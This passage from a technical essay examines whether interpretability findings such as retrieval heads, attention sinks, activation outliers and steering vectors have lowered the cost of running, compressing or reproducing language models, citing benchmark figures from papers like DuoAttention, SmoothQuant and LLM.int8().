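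They looked for these heads with the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a short statement (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asks the model about it. One needle was that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. A head counts as copying a token if, when the model writes that token, the head attends most to the same token in the needle. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies, so a head that copies 9 out of 10 scores 0.9. The researchers averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens.

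In all the models tested, from four families, only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and between 45% and 73% scored zero. Fine-tuned models kept largely the same retrieval heads as the models they came from, which suggests that the heads form during the original training.

A high score shows only that a head attends to the right place while the model copies. To find out whether the model depends on these heads, the researchers compared disabling the top-scoring ones with disabling the same number of random heads. Disabling 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score on the needle test below 50 out of 100. Disabling random heads lowered the scores much less. The damaged models still wrote fluently but made up the answer, recommending a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge instead of the sandwich.

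The same heads mattered when a model reasoned step by step, because it has to keep referring back to the question, but they mattered little when it answered directly from what it had learned in training.

Wu and colleagues noted that the cache for 100,000 tokens takes over 50 GB in Llama-2-7B, where heads don't share keys and values. They suggested that future research could delete most of the cache for all heads except retrieval heads. Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024) did this six months later in *DuoAttention*. (Guangxuan Xiao worked on all three papers.) Their method keeps the full cache for retrieval heads and only attention sinks and recent tokens for the rest, called streaming heads. In a preliminary test, limiting retrieval heads to sinks and recent tokens badly damaged a model's ability to recall a hidden passkey, while limiting streaming heads barely affected it.

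To sort the heads, they gave each key-value head an adjustable number α between 0 and 1, starting at 1, and mixed two versions of its output:

output = α × (output with the full cache) + (1 − α) × (output with sinks and recent tokens only).

The model then read long texts containing ten hidden passkeys and had to repeat the passkeys. An algorithm adjusted only the α values, to minimise two quantities together. The first was the difference between the final activations of the mixed model and the original, measured on the passkey tokens. The second was the sum of all the α values, multiplied by 0.05, which pushed each α towards zero unless the head needed the full cache. The adjustment took 2,000 steps, which ran in hours on eight chips. Heads whose α ended above a chosen threshold kept the full cache.

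| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and values | separate for each head | shared within groups |
| Key-value heads that keep the full cache | 25% | 50% |
| Largest reduction in memory | 2.55 times | 1.67 times |
| Largest speedup in generating text | 2.18 times | 1.50 times |
| Largest speedup in reading the prompt | 1.73 times | 1.63 times |
| Average on 21 long-text tasks, full cache | 37.52 | 40.08 |
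| Average on the same tasks, DuoAttention | 34.49 | 40.21 |

The paper describes the loss of accuracy as minimal, which is fair for the version of Llama-3-8B it tested, although some individual scores changed more than the average. The score on one Chinese-language task fell from 38 to 30, while the score on a test of finding passages rose from 81 to 87. The loss was larger for Llama-2-7B, whose average score fell by about 8%, but it still scored far higher than StreamingLLM with a cache of the same size, which scored 27.80.

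Llama-3.1-8B's cache has the same shape as Llama-3-8B's, so the 50% setting is a reasonable guess for the worked example. Half of the key-value heads keep all 128,000 tokens, which takes 8.39 GB. The other half keep 64 initial tokens and 256 recent ones, which takes 0.02 GB. The cache takes 8.4 GB in total instead of 16.8, so the 80 GB chip can hold seven conversations instead of three. Someone who runs a single conversation gains less, because the weights don't shrink. Their total memory use falls from about 33 GB to 24 GB.

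Halving the cache saves much less memory than one might expect from the 5% figure. If only 5% of the cache had to stay complete, the example would need 0.9 GB. Part of the difference arises because four attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B share each set of keys and values, and the set has to stay complete if any of the four needs it. If the 5% of heads that need a complete set were scattered at random, about 19% of the sets would have to stay complete.

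The saving also depends on what counts as a retrieval head. Wu and colleagues used the term for heads that copy exact words, while DuoAttention uses it for heads that change the model's output when their attention is restricted. Park and Park measured how much attention a head gives to anything outside a local window. With a loose threshold, they classed over 90% of the key-value heads in Qwen2.5-7B as retrieval heads. Keeping the full cache for 90% of heads in the worked example would save less than 2 GB.

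Simply measuring attention patterns would not have been enough to build DuoAttention this well. Sharkey and colleagues warn that attention patterns can often mislead, and DuoAttention's experiments support this. In a comparison using the same passkey texts, DuoAttention preserved recall much better than a method that sorts heads by attention alone. An earlier method, FastGen, used attention patterns to decide what each head could discard, before anyone had named retrieval heads. On a set of long-text tasks with Llama-3-8B, FastGen averaged 32.82 and DuoAttention averaged 40.01, even though FastGen kept slightly more of the cache.

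But the improvement over simple measurement came from an optimisation procedure, not from a deeper understanding of how the heads work. The procedure tests how the output changes when a head loses its long memory, and it would work just as well without any knowledge of what the head does. Interpretability probably contributed most by indicating what to protect. Training α on hidden passkeys gave much better results than training it on ordinary text, where nearby words are usually enough to predict the next one. The work on retrieval heads made passkeys a natural choice, though someone who had only seen models fail the needle test might have chosen them too.

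The work on induction heads is the clearer case of spillover. It was meant to explain how models learn from their prompts, and it helped lead, two papers later, to lower memory use. StreamingLLM and DuoAttention were meant to make inference cheaper from the start.

### What released models use

Some models no longer need to use the first token as an attention sink. Miller proposed adding 1 to the sum in softmax, so that the attention weights can total less than 1. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models that use a version of this idea. Each head has a learned number s and adds e^s to the sum. If e^s makes up 90% of the sum, the head gives only 10% of its attention to actual tokens, and *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model discards the rest. OpenAI cites the research on attention sinks as a precedent, so the link from the finding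 to a released model is documented.

The cache saving in gpt-oss-120b comes from its layers, which alternate between full attention and a window of 128 tokens, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. The learned number doesn't shrink the cache by itself. With 36 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 64, the formula gives 9.4 GB for 128,000 tokens at 2 bytes if every layer keeps every token. Since half the layers keep only 128 tokens, the cache takes 4.7 GB. OpenAI took the alternating layers from GPT-3, which is older than the work on sinks. In a long text, a head in a windowed layer can't attend to the first token, so a built-in place for spare attention may help these layers work, but it isn't clear how much. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) mentions more stable training as the benefit.

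*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that gpt-oss still directs a lot of attention to the first token despite its built-in sink, particularly in the middle layers. The paper hypothesizes that the first token also supplies a fixed adjustment to the activations, which the built-in sink can't do because it is a learned number with no value vector. If so, the original explanation, that sinks hold unwanted attention, was incomplete, though StreamingLLM worked anyway.

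Alibaba's Qwen team removed most of the sink in another way, by multiplying each head's output by a learned gate between 0 and 1 (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*). A gate near 0 shuts off a head whose output isn't useful. The first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. The gate makes the model up to 2% slower, so it doesn't make inference cheaper, but it did improve performance. A model with 15 billion weights went from 58.8% to 60.8% on a test of general knowledge, and training became more stable.

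The team found the gain by trial and error, comparing some 30 variants of gates, which have been common in neural networks since the 1990s. Their analysis of sinks helped explain the gain but doesn't seem to have led them to the gate. The conference version of *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* states that Qwen3-Next, a released family of models, uses the gate, and Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5* describes it in the next generation. In both generations, only one layer in four has full attention, and the others use a cheaper substitute. This substitute lowers the cost of long texts far more than the gate does.

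Park and Park describe a newer family of methods that keeps the whole cache but reads only parts of it. The software divides the cache into blocks, compares the current token with a short summary of each block, and fetches the best matches. This saves time but not storage. They propose a chip that makes these comparisons with light, and only for retrieval heads. In simulations on Qwen2.5-7B, it found every needle in texts of up to 64,000 tokens with 32 times less memory traffic. Because they class over 90% of that model's heads as retrieval heads, nearly all of the saving must come from choosing blocks rather than sorting heads. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) optimises retrieval heads to make models better at long texts rather than cheaper to run.

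StreamingLLM is available in widely used serving software, and learned sinks and gates are part of released models. There is much less public evidence that any large service runs DuoAttention or a similar method, though the companies behind closed models rarely describe how they serve them. Developers designing a new model can build in windowed layers from the start, so DuoAttention is more useful to people who have an open-weight model and can't afford to train another.

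### Skipping tokens and layers

Engineers can also save computation by leaving out some of the work for a particular input. (Removing parts of a model permanently, or storing them with fewer bits, makes the model itself smaller.) Zhang and colleagues list several methods of this kind:

- TokenSkip shortens a model's written reasoning by leaving out the tokens that contribute least to it.
- LayerSkip and GateSkip bypass some layers while the model is running.
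- In mixture-of-experts models, the software can skip sub-networks to which the model itself assigns a low score.

Skipping a layer can work because each transformer layer adds its results to the activations it receives rather than replacing them. If a layer adds very little, the next one gets almost the same input whether or not that layer runs.

The survey classifies nearly all of these methods as relying on magnitude analysis, which ranks parts of a model by the size of their numerical values. It calls this a "lightweight heuristic" and warns that a large activation doesn't prove a part is necessary, since a later layer may cancel it. It recommends testing candidates by intervening on them, as Wu and colleagues did with retrieval heads, but this requires running the model again for every part tested, which takes a lot of compute in a large model.

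An engineer who wants to skip layers often doesn't need that proof. They can rank the layers by a measure that takes little compute, skip the lowest-ranked ones, and check whether the model's scores hold up. The check can still give unexpected results. For example, Zhang and colleagues describe a few "super experts" in mixture-of-experts models whose removal ruins the model's reasoning. These experts were also found by the size of their activations.

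## Findings that make a model smaller

A smaller KV cache doesn't help someone whose machine can't hold the model's weights. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take 350 GB at 2 bytes each, more than four 80 GB chips can hold. Engineers shrink models mainly by quantizing their numbers or removing parts of them. Some of these methods came from looking at the activations inside trained models.

### How one large number spoils the rest

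Quantization rounds each number to a whole-number multiple of a fixed step. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *SmoothQuant*, give the usual formula for N bits:

step = largest absolute value ÷ (2^(N−1) − 1).

With 8 bits, the divisor is 127. The software divides every number in a group by the step, rounds the result to a whole number between −127 and 127, and stores that. Multiplying the stored number by the step gives roughly the original number.

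If the largest value in the group is 1, the step is about 0.008, so a value of 0.5 is stored as 64 and comes back as 0.504. If one number in the group is 60, the step grows to 0.47, so 0.5 is stored as 1 and everything below about 0.24 becomes zero. With 4 bits, the divisor is only 7, so the step is 8.6 and everything below 4.3 becomes zero.

Quantizing a model's weights alone saves storage, but to speed up the arithmetic as well, the chip has to multiply low-precision weights by low-precision activations. Weights are usually easy to quantize because their values are spread fairly evenly. Activations are harder because, in large language models, a few are about a hundred times bigger than most of the others.

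### Outlier features and LLM.int8()

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, found where these large values occur. The activations at one layer form a grid with a row for each token and a column for each position in the token's list of numbers. In a model with 6.7 billion weights, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outliers across all layers, but they fell in only six columns, which the researchers called outlier features.

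Outliers affected 65% of layers in models with 6 billion weights and all layers at 6.7 billion, the size at which existing 8-bit methods began to fail. The change looks sudden when plotted against size, but it is gradual when plotted against perplexity, which falls as models get better at predicting text.

The outliers can't be discarded, because the model's performance depends on having accurate values for them. When the researchers set the outlier columns to zero, seven at most, perplexity rose by 600–1,000%. Zeroing seven random columns raised it by about 0.1%.

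The outliers' location also explained why a popular remedy, giving each token its own rounding step, didn't work. An outlier column runs through nearly every row, so nearly every token's step was too coarse. LLM.int8() therefore multiplies any column containing a value of 6 or more at 16 bits and the remaining 99.9% of values at 8 bits, then adds the results.

Rounding weights to 8 bits while keeping the outlier columns at higher precision made BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion weights, 1.96 times smaller. On a model with 13 billion weights, perplexity stayed at 12.45 with this method, whereas plain 8-bit rounding raised it to 19.08. Dettmers and colleagues call their analysis of the outliers critical to the method, and it's hard to see how they would have known which columns to protect without it.

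### SmoothQuant

Splitting the multiplication is hard to do efficiently on a chip. Dettmers and colleagues measured a roughly twofold speedup on the largest matrices, but in SmoothQuant's tests on models of up to 30 billion weights, LLM.int8() was nearly always slower than the 16-bit original. Using a separate step size for every column would preserve accuracy, but chips can't apply them efficiently during a multiplication.

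SmoothQuant, whose first author later worked on StreamingLLM and DuoAttention, gets a similar effect by rescaling. It divides each column of activations by a number s and multiplies the matching weights by s, so the product stays the same. In its standard setting,

s = √(largest activation in the column ÷ largest matching weight).

If a column's activations reach 60 and its weights reach 0.6, then s = √(60/0.6) = 10, and both peak at 6 after scaling. An ordinary column whose activations and weights both peak at 0.6 has s = 1 and doesn't change. If 6 is now the largest activation in the grid, the step falls from 0.47 to 0.047, and a value of 0.5 in the ordinary column is more than ten steps from zero instead of one. The weights become harder to quantize, but they had more precision than they needed.

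The software calculates s once, from 512 sample sentences, and builds it into the model before anyone uses the model. On OPT-175B, an open-weight model from Meta, average accuracy on four tests was 71.6% at 16 bits, 32.3% with simple 8-bit quantization and 71.1% with the fastest version of SmoothQuant. Memory use nearly halved, and OPT-175B ran about as fast on four chips as it had on eight, or faster. Smaller OPT models, tested on a single chip, ran up to 1.56 times faster. A model with 530 billion weights fitted on eight chips instead of 16, with the same average accuracy of 73.1%.

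### Where the large values come from

Neither method depended on knowing why models produce outliers. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) attributed them to the softmax problem behind attention sinks. Training pushes a head that has nothing useful to add toward giving the informative tokens zero weight. Softmax never outputs exactly zero, so training keeps pushing its inputs further apart, which creates very large activations elsewhere in the network. The paper tested two changes to attention, one of them a gate that can turn off a head's output. Models trained with either change had much smaller outliers, and ordinary 8-bit quantization then worked without further effort.

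*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a rarer and more extreme kind of value. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the about 40,000 activations at a layer were of this kind. They were always in the same two columns, at the first token and the first full stop or line break. The largest was 2,622, more than 10,000 times the median.

These values hardly change from one text to another, so the researchers tested whether they act as constants. Setting the four values to zero reduced average accuracy from 68.95% to 36.75%, not far above guessing, and the model could no longer predict text at all. Setting them to their usual averages left accuracy at 68.94%, which suggests that they do act as large constants. Heads that attend to these tokens add nearly the same amount to every other token, which is how the massive activations help produce attention sinks.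 When the researchers trained a small GPT-2 with a built-in constant key and value for each head, it performed just as well and developed no massive activations.

This does not explain the outlier features that Dettmers and colleagues found. Sun and colleagues found that none of the 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B or the 25 in LLaMA2-13B were in the same columns as the massive activations. The two also cause different problems. A massive activation appears at only a few tokens, so giving each token its own step limits the damage, while an outlier feature affects nearly every token.

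*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) comes closer to explaining the outlier features, because it studies columns that are large at every token. Each layer begins by dividing a token's list of numbers by the list's overall size, so one very large number makes all the others smaller. The paper argues that models use outliers to control this rescaling. Adding a small gate after the division reduced the outliers and made the model easier to quantize, with performance at least as good as before.

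*House of Cards* (2024) traced massive activations further back, to an early feed-forward network, the part of a layer that processes each token on its own. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a single number in that network's input determines whether a token develops massive activations. This is good mechanistic work, but it appeared in October 2026, nearly four years after SmoothQuant.

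### From 8 bits to 4

The next advance needed less knowledge of the model's insides. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates each list of activations, which spreads a large value over the whole list. If one of 4,096 numbers is 60 and the rest are near zero, an even spread makes each number about 60 ÷ √4,096, or 0.94. QuaRot builds the rotation into the weights so that the model's output doesn't change. The rotations are partly random, and the engineer doesn't have to find the outliers first.

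QuaRot stores weights, activations and the KV cache at 4 bits, about a quarter of their original size, and keeps 99% of the accuracy on standard tests. At 6 or 8 bits, simple rounding after QuaRot's rotation step loses no accuracy.

Knowing about particular outliers still helps a little. *SmoothRot* (Czakó, Kertész and Szénási, 2025) combined rotation with SmoothQuant's rescaling to handle massive outliers, and reduced the accuracy gap between 4-bit and 16-bit models by about 10–30%. But *OffQ* (2026) describes full 4-bit quantization as unreliable even with the best rotation methods, and proposes another way to absorb the outliers.

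Developers of leading open-weight models have mostly gone around this problem. They use 4 bits for the weights, which were never the difficult part, and let the model adapt to the rounding during training:

- Moonshot AI trained Kimi-K3 with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations from the first stage of fine-tuning onward, according to NVIDIA.
- *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 4-bit training for the expert sub-networks, which take up much of the memory, and for one part of the attention calculation.

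Both use the MXFP4 format, in which each block of 32 numbers shares a scale, so a large value can reduce the precision of only the other 31 numbers in its block. MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per number, including the scales. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company's newest open-weight model has roughly three trillion weights. That many weights would take 6 TB at 16 bits each and about 1.6 TB in MXFP4.

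How much quantization affects a model's error depends heavily on which parts are quantized. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) quantized weights in a 125-billion-weight Qwen model to about 4 bits each. The model's error changed by less than 1% when only the experts were quantized, but rose by about 10–12% when the other large matrices were quantized too. An engineer can discover this by trying both.

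### Losses in reasoning

Standard tests can miss some of the damage from compression. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found that models trained to reason step by step lost no accuracy with 8-bit weights and activations, or with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. At lower precision, losses were larger on harder problems and in models trained with reinforcement learning.

Quantized models sometimes fail for reasons other than lost ability. In up to 52% of the failures that *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) examined, the quantized model reached the right answer partway through and then abandoned it. The researchers fed the same text to the original and quantized models and compared the probabilities they gave to the next token. The tokens whose probabilities differed most included "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", which send the reasoning in a new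 direction.

Unnecessary reasoning also costs money. If quantization halves the price per token but the model writes 20% more tokens, the saving is 40% rather than 50%.

### Removing layers for good

Removing a layer saves its share of the weights, the cache and the arithmetic. The best layers to remove, as with skipping, are those that add little to their input. If the activations hardly change between two points in the model, the layers in between might all be unnecessary.

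In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) tested layer removal on seven models. They measured the angle between the list of activations at a text's last token before a block of layers and the list after it. Dividing the angle by 180° gives a distance of 0 if the lists point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. For each block size, they deleted the block with the smallest average distance and connected the layers on either side. They then "healed" the model with a small amount of further training, which fitted on a single 40 GB chip.

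On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, scores stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then suddenly fell to the level of guessing. The drop came after removing 45–55% of layers in the Llama-2 family, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Removing about 40% of Llama-2-70B's layers could therefore save roughly 56 GB of its 140 GB with little change in its MMLU score. Scores on BoolQ, a test of reading comprehension, followed a similar pattern.

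But scores on two reasoning tests, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HellaSwag (common sense), began to fall as soon as Gromov and colleagues removed any layers. MMLU scores stayed fairly flat even when the model had to write out its reasoning first, which is evidence against the explanation that small errors build up over a long answer. Gromov and colleagues tentatively concluded that deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge. That makes the method a poor fit for current models, which people use largely for mathematics, programming and other multi-step work.

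The similarity measurements also turned out to be mostly unnecessary. In nearly every model the most similar layers were deep ones, other than the last, so the researchers tried deleting the deepest layers except the last. This worked much worse than choosing layers by similarity before healing, but about as well afterwards. It also doesn't require the engineer to run the full model.

*Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) describes another difficulty for more elaborate searches. Removing one layer changes the input to all the later ones, so the damage from removing two layers isn't the sum of the damage from removing each. The paper finds that the calibration set-up used to judge the layers matters more than the search method.

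Looking inside the model helped enormously in 2022, when the alternative was plain 8-bit rounding, but it has helped much less since. Random rotations handle outliers without locating them, training adapts the weights to 4 bits, and deleting the deepest layers does about as well as choosing which layers to delete by similarity.

### What compression changes

All these methods need the model's weights, so anyone can compress an open-weight model, but only the company that built a closed model can compress it.

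Compression reduces the hardware needed to run a model. Dettmers and colleagues listed the largest models that common machines could run in 2022. The number in most of the models' names is the number of weights in billions.

| Machine | At 16 bits | At 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Server with eight 80 GB chips | OPT-175B | OPT-175B |
| Server with eight 40 GB chips | OPT-66B | OPT-175B |
| Server with eight 24 GB gaming cards | OPT-66B | OPT-175B |
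| Desktop with four 24 GB gaming cards | OPT-30B | OPT-66B |
| Free cloud service with 12 GB | GPT-2 1.3B | T5-11B |

The best-equipped server could already run the largest model, so compression let its owner serve more people but not run a better model. The other machines could now run models that had been too big for them.

None of this raises peak capability directly, but the savings can be used for training. For example, DeepSeek-V4's developers used the 4-bit weights to generate rollouts for reinforcement learning.

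### What counts as interpretability

How much of this is spillover from interpretability depends partly on how broadly the field is defined. Zhang and colleagues' definition includes ranking parts of a model by the size of their activations. By that standard, the outlier analysis behind LLM.int8(), SmoothQuant's column measurements and Gromov and colleagues' comparison of layers all count as interpretability, and interpretability was essential to making accurate 8-bit versions of the largest models of 2022.

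Sharkey and colleagues use "mechanistic interpretability" more narrowly, for research into the mechanisms that let a network solve a general class of problems. They treat it as one of three threads in interpretability, alongside building models that are interpretable by design and explaining individual decisions. Under this narrower definition, interpretability has done very little to make models smaller. LLM.int8() and SmoothQuant don't explain how a model solves anything. The work on massive activations comes closer to fitting the definition, because it proposes a mechanism and tests it by intervening, but it came after the main 8-bit methods and has had only a modest effect on compression.

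The broad definition is better for counting effects on capability, because a finding that lowers the cost of running a model does so whatever its developers call their research. But spillover also has to be unintended, and most of these savings were intended. Dettmers et al. and Xiao et al. studied outliers in order to compress models. The clearest candidate for spillover is layer removal. Gromov et al. credit part of their intuition to the logit lens, a 2020 interpretability method that reads off a model's provisional prediction at each layer. It showed that these predictions change only gradually from layer to layer. Even so, they started their project because of a competition to make language models more efficient.

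A broad definition therefore includes many engineers who aim to make models cheaper. If safety researchers kept their own findings private, it would have little effect on that work.

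## Findings that make a capability cheaper to reproduce

A company without a closed model's weights can't compress that model, but it can still build its own with the same capability, usually for less than the first developer paid. Interpretability would contribute if knowing how the first model works lowered that cost further.

### Learning from a stronger model's answers

The usual way to reproduce a capability cheaply is distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). In its original form, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. A rival copying a closed model usually can't see all those probabilities, so it sends the model prompts, stores the answers, and trains the student to predict them token by token. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body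 of leading AI developers, describes distillation as transferring capabilities to smaller models "with minimal performance loss".

The saving can be especially large for skills that the teacher learned through reinforcement learning. A student that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts needs 20 attempts, on average, for each success, while a teacher that solves it 90% of the time needs 1.1. Even if each teacher attempt costs ten times as much, a correct solution from the teacher costs the same as 11 student attempts. If the student succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, the teacher's solution is about 900 times cheaper at the same prices.

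The student also learns more from each solution. Reinforcement learning often gives a whole attempt a single score, which doesn't show which steps helped. A teacher's solution of 2,000 tokens contains 2,000 examples of what to write next. The developer can store the teacher's solutions and reuse them, unlike the attempts in reinforcement learning. Whoever copies the result also skips the failed experiments that the first developer paid for.

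Distillation still requires a model for the student to start from, though a developer can download an open-weight one instead of paying to train it. The student tends to perform no better than its teacher.

### Steering with a reasoning model's help

Reasoning models write out long step-by-step working before they answer. Developers make them by further training a base model, which has only learned to predict text. If the base model already has the necessary skills, a small change in the right place might be enough to bring them out.

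A steering vector is a list of numbers, one for each of a token's activations, that software adds to those activations while the model runs. The model's weights stay the same. Researchers traditionally made these vectors by subtracting a model's activations on one kind of text from its activations on another. For example, they subtracted activations on negative reviews from those on positive reviews to get a vector for making the model's output more positive.

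Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, took nine pairs of base and reasoning models and tried to reach the reasoning model's performance by steering the base model:

1. They averaged the reasoning model's activations over each sentence of its working. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a short list of features, then sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 categories. These correspond to operations such as checking a result or backtracking.
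2. They ran the same text through the base model and found the places where the two models would have written different tokens. For each category, they trained a vector that made the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's token.
3. On a new problem, both models predict each token. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine the category, and the software adds the matching vector to the base model's activations before the base model writes the token.

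Four of the reasoning models, the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) family, were trained with reinforcement learning alone. Another four were distilled from DeepSeek's R1. The last, QwQ-32B, was trained on demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH500, a set of 500 hard mathematics problems, and the share of the gap between base and reasoning model that steering closed. The last column gives the same share for GSM8K, a set of easier school problems.

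| Reasoning model | Base model alone | Base model with steering | Reasoning model | Gap closed, MATH500 | Gap closed, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95% | 83% |
| ORZ-1.5B | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% | 71% |
| ORZ-7B | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50% | 88% |
| ORZ-32B | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% | 94% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 6% | −3% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1% | −3% |
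| R1-Distill-14B | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 18% | 22% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% | 32% |
| QwQ-32B | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% | 29% |

Across these two tests and a third set of mathematics problems, steering closed about 76% of the gap for the ORZ models and 11% for the other five. For the larger ORZ models on hard problems, it closed only about half of the gap. ORZ-32B's base model, when steered, still got 18% of MATH500 wrong, compared with 4% for ORZ-32B itself.

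The vectors seem to work for the reason Venhoff and colleagues give. They repeated the experiment on two ORZ pairs, where the full method closed about 77% of the gap. Choosing the category at random cut this to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length made the models perform worse than they did with no steering. The method steered only about 5–12% of the tokens, too few for the vectors to be determining the answers. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has.

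This is an interesting result about training, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed for reasoning. The reasoning model has to run alongside the base model for every token, so the pair needs roughly twice the computation of the reasoning model alone, and it usually scores lower. With a classifier that read the base model's activations, the reasoning model might not be needed at inference. None of the results in the table used such a classifier, and training the vectors would still require the reasoning model.

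It would also require the stronger model's activations, which customers of a closed service don't get. Someone who has the weights can get the activations, but can also just run the model.

The low scores for the R1 students show that the vectors reproduced little of what distillation had added. This also matters because companies usually copy each other's models by distillation. Venhoff and colleagues think that imitating a teacher gives the student new ways of reasoning, which a vector can't bring out in the base model, but they admit that their way of training the vectors might have worked badly for these pairs.

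### Steering without a stronger model

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors without a teacher. They put one trainable vector at the end of every layer, froze the original weights, and adjusted the vectors by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when it solved a mathematics problem and gave the answer in a required format. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token, this means training 131,072 numbers instead of 8 billion.

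They compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning on all the weights and with LoRA, a common technique that freezes the weights and trains small corrections to them. These are the percentages of problems solved when training and test problems came from the same collection:

| Model and test | Before training | All weights | Vectors only | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 0.6 | 78.9 | 73.8 | 76.5 |
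| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 29.3 | 86.5 | 79.9 | 85.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 1.1 | 76.5 | 70.4 | 74.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 1.5 | 44.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 28.7 | 70.4 | 65.3 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 0.8 | 27.4 | 22.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH | 32.5 | 52.4 | 50.8 | 50.4 |

The vectors sometimes beat full training and at worst scored about 7 points below it, including in tests on the collection they were not trained on.

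Some of this gain probably doesn't reflect better reasoning. In this experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.6% on GSM8K before training, but Venhoff and colleagues measured 51.9% for the same model. Sinii and colleagues gave no credit for correct answers in the wrong format, so the vectors may have mainly taught the model to present answers it could already find.

Measured from the starting scores in the table, the vectors recovered 94% of the gain from full training on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 92% for Llama-3.1-8B and 88% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Using Venhoff and colleagues' starting scores instead gives more cautious estimates of 81%, 80% and 47%. These estimates are rough because the two groups used different prompts and grading, but the drop for the mathematics model is too large to ignore.

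Sinii and colleagues say that training so few numbers drastically reduces computing and storage needs. They are right about storage. At 2 bytes per number, the vectors for Llama-3.1-8B take about 0.26 MB, and anyone with a copy of that model could download and add them. The saving in computation is probably much smaller, because the model still has to generate all its attempts, which takes up much of the training time. The training algorithm also has to trace errors back through the frozen layers to reach the early vectors.

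LoRA, which did not come out of interpretability research, makes similar savings. It scored higher than the vectors in 13 of Sinii and colleagues' 16 comparisons. Venhoff and colleagues report that Ward and colleagues had earlier recovered 73–90% of reasoning performance with the smallest possible form of LoRA. So engineers can make such small changes without interpretability, though it may help explain why they are enough.

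A later paper, *Label-free steering* (2026), trains the same kind of vectors on problems without known answers, using a reward that it derives from the model's own attempts. This removes the cost of collecting answers, but the model still has to make the attempts. (*Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses steering vectors to train the weights themselves, which is a different use.)

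Sinii and colleagues take their results as evidence that the base models already knew how to reason. They acknowledge that this depends on assuming that a vector can only amplify what is already in the model. If that assumption is right, steering can't give a model a skill it lacks, and somebody still has to pay for a base model that has it.

Learning from a strong teacher's text took Llama-3.1-8B much further than either form of reinforcement learning in Sinii and colleagues' experiment. There, the model solved 22% of the MATH problems with vectors trained by reinforcement learning and 27% with full reinforcement learning. R1-Distill-8B, which started from the same base model and learned from R1's written answers, solved 94% of MATH500 in Venhoff and colleagues' tests. The comparison isn't fair, since DeepSeek used far more training data and the grading differed, but format can't explain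 a gap of nearly 70 points.

### Transferring features and circuits

If two models represent the same ideas in similar ways, researchers might be able to move knowledge directly from one to the other. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) learns a mapping, or "stitch", between the activations of a small model and a larger one, then uses it to transfer a sparse autoencoder trained on the small model to the larger one.

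The transferred autoencoder performed poorly by itself, partly because it could only detect features within the part of the larger model's activations that the stitch reached. But using it as the starting point for training a new autoencoder took 30–50% less computation than starting from scratch to reach a high standard of accuracy, including the computation for the stitch, in a pair of models from the open Pythia family. This helps interpretability researchers, but it doesn't make the larger model more capable, because a sparse autoencoder is a tool for examining a model.

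*Circuit Distillation* (2025) tries to transfer a skill from a teacher model to a student model. Ordinary distillation trains the student only to match the teacher's outputs. Circuit distillation also rewards the student when its parts behave like the matching parts of the teacher's circuit, which is a group of parts that together do a particular job. Students trained this way performed better than those trained on outputs alone.

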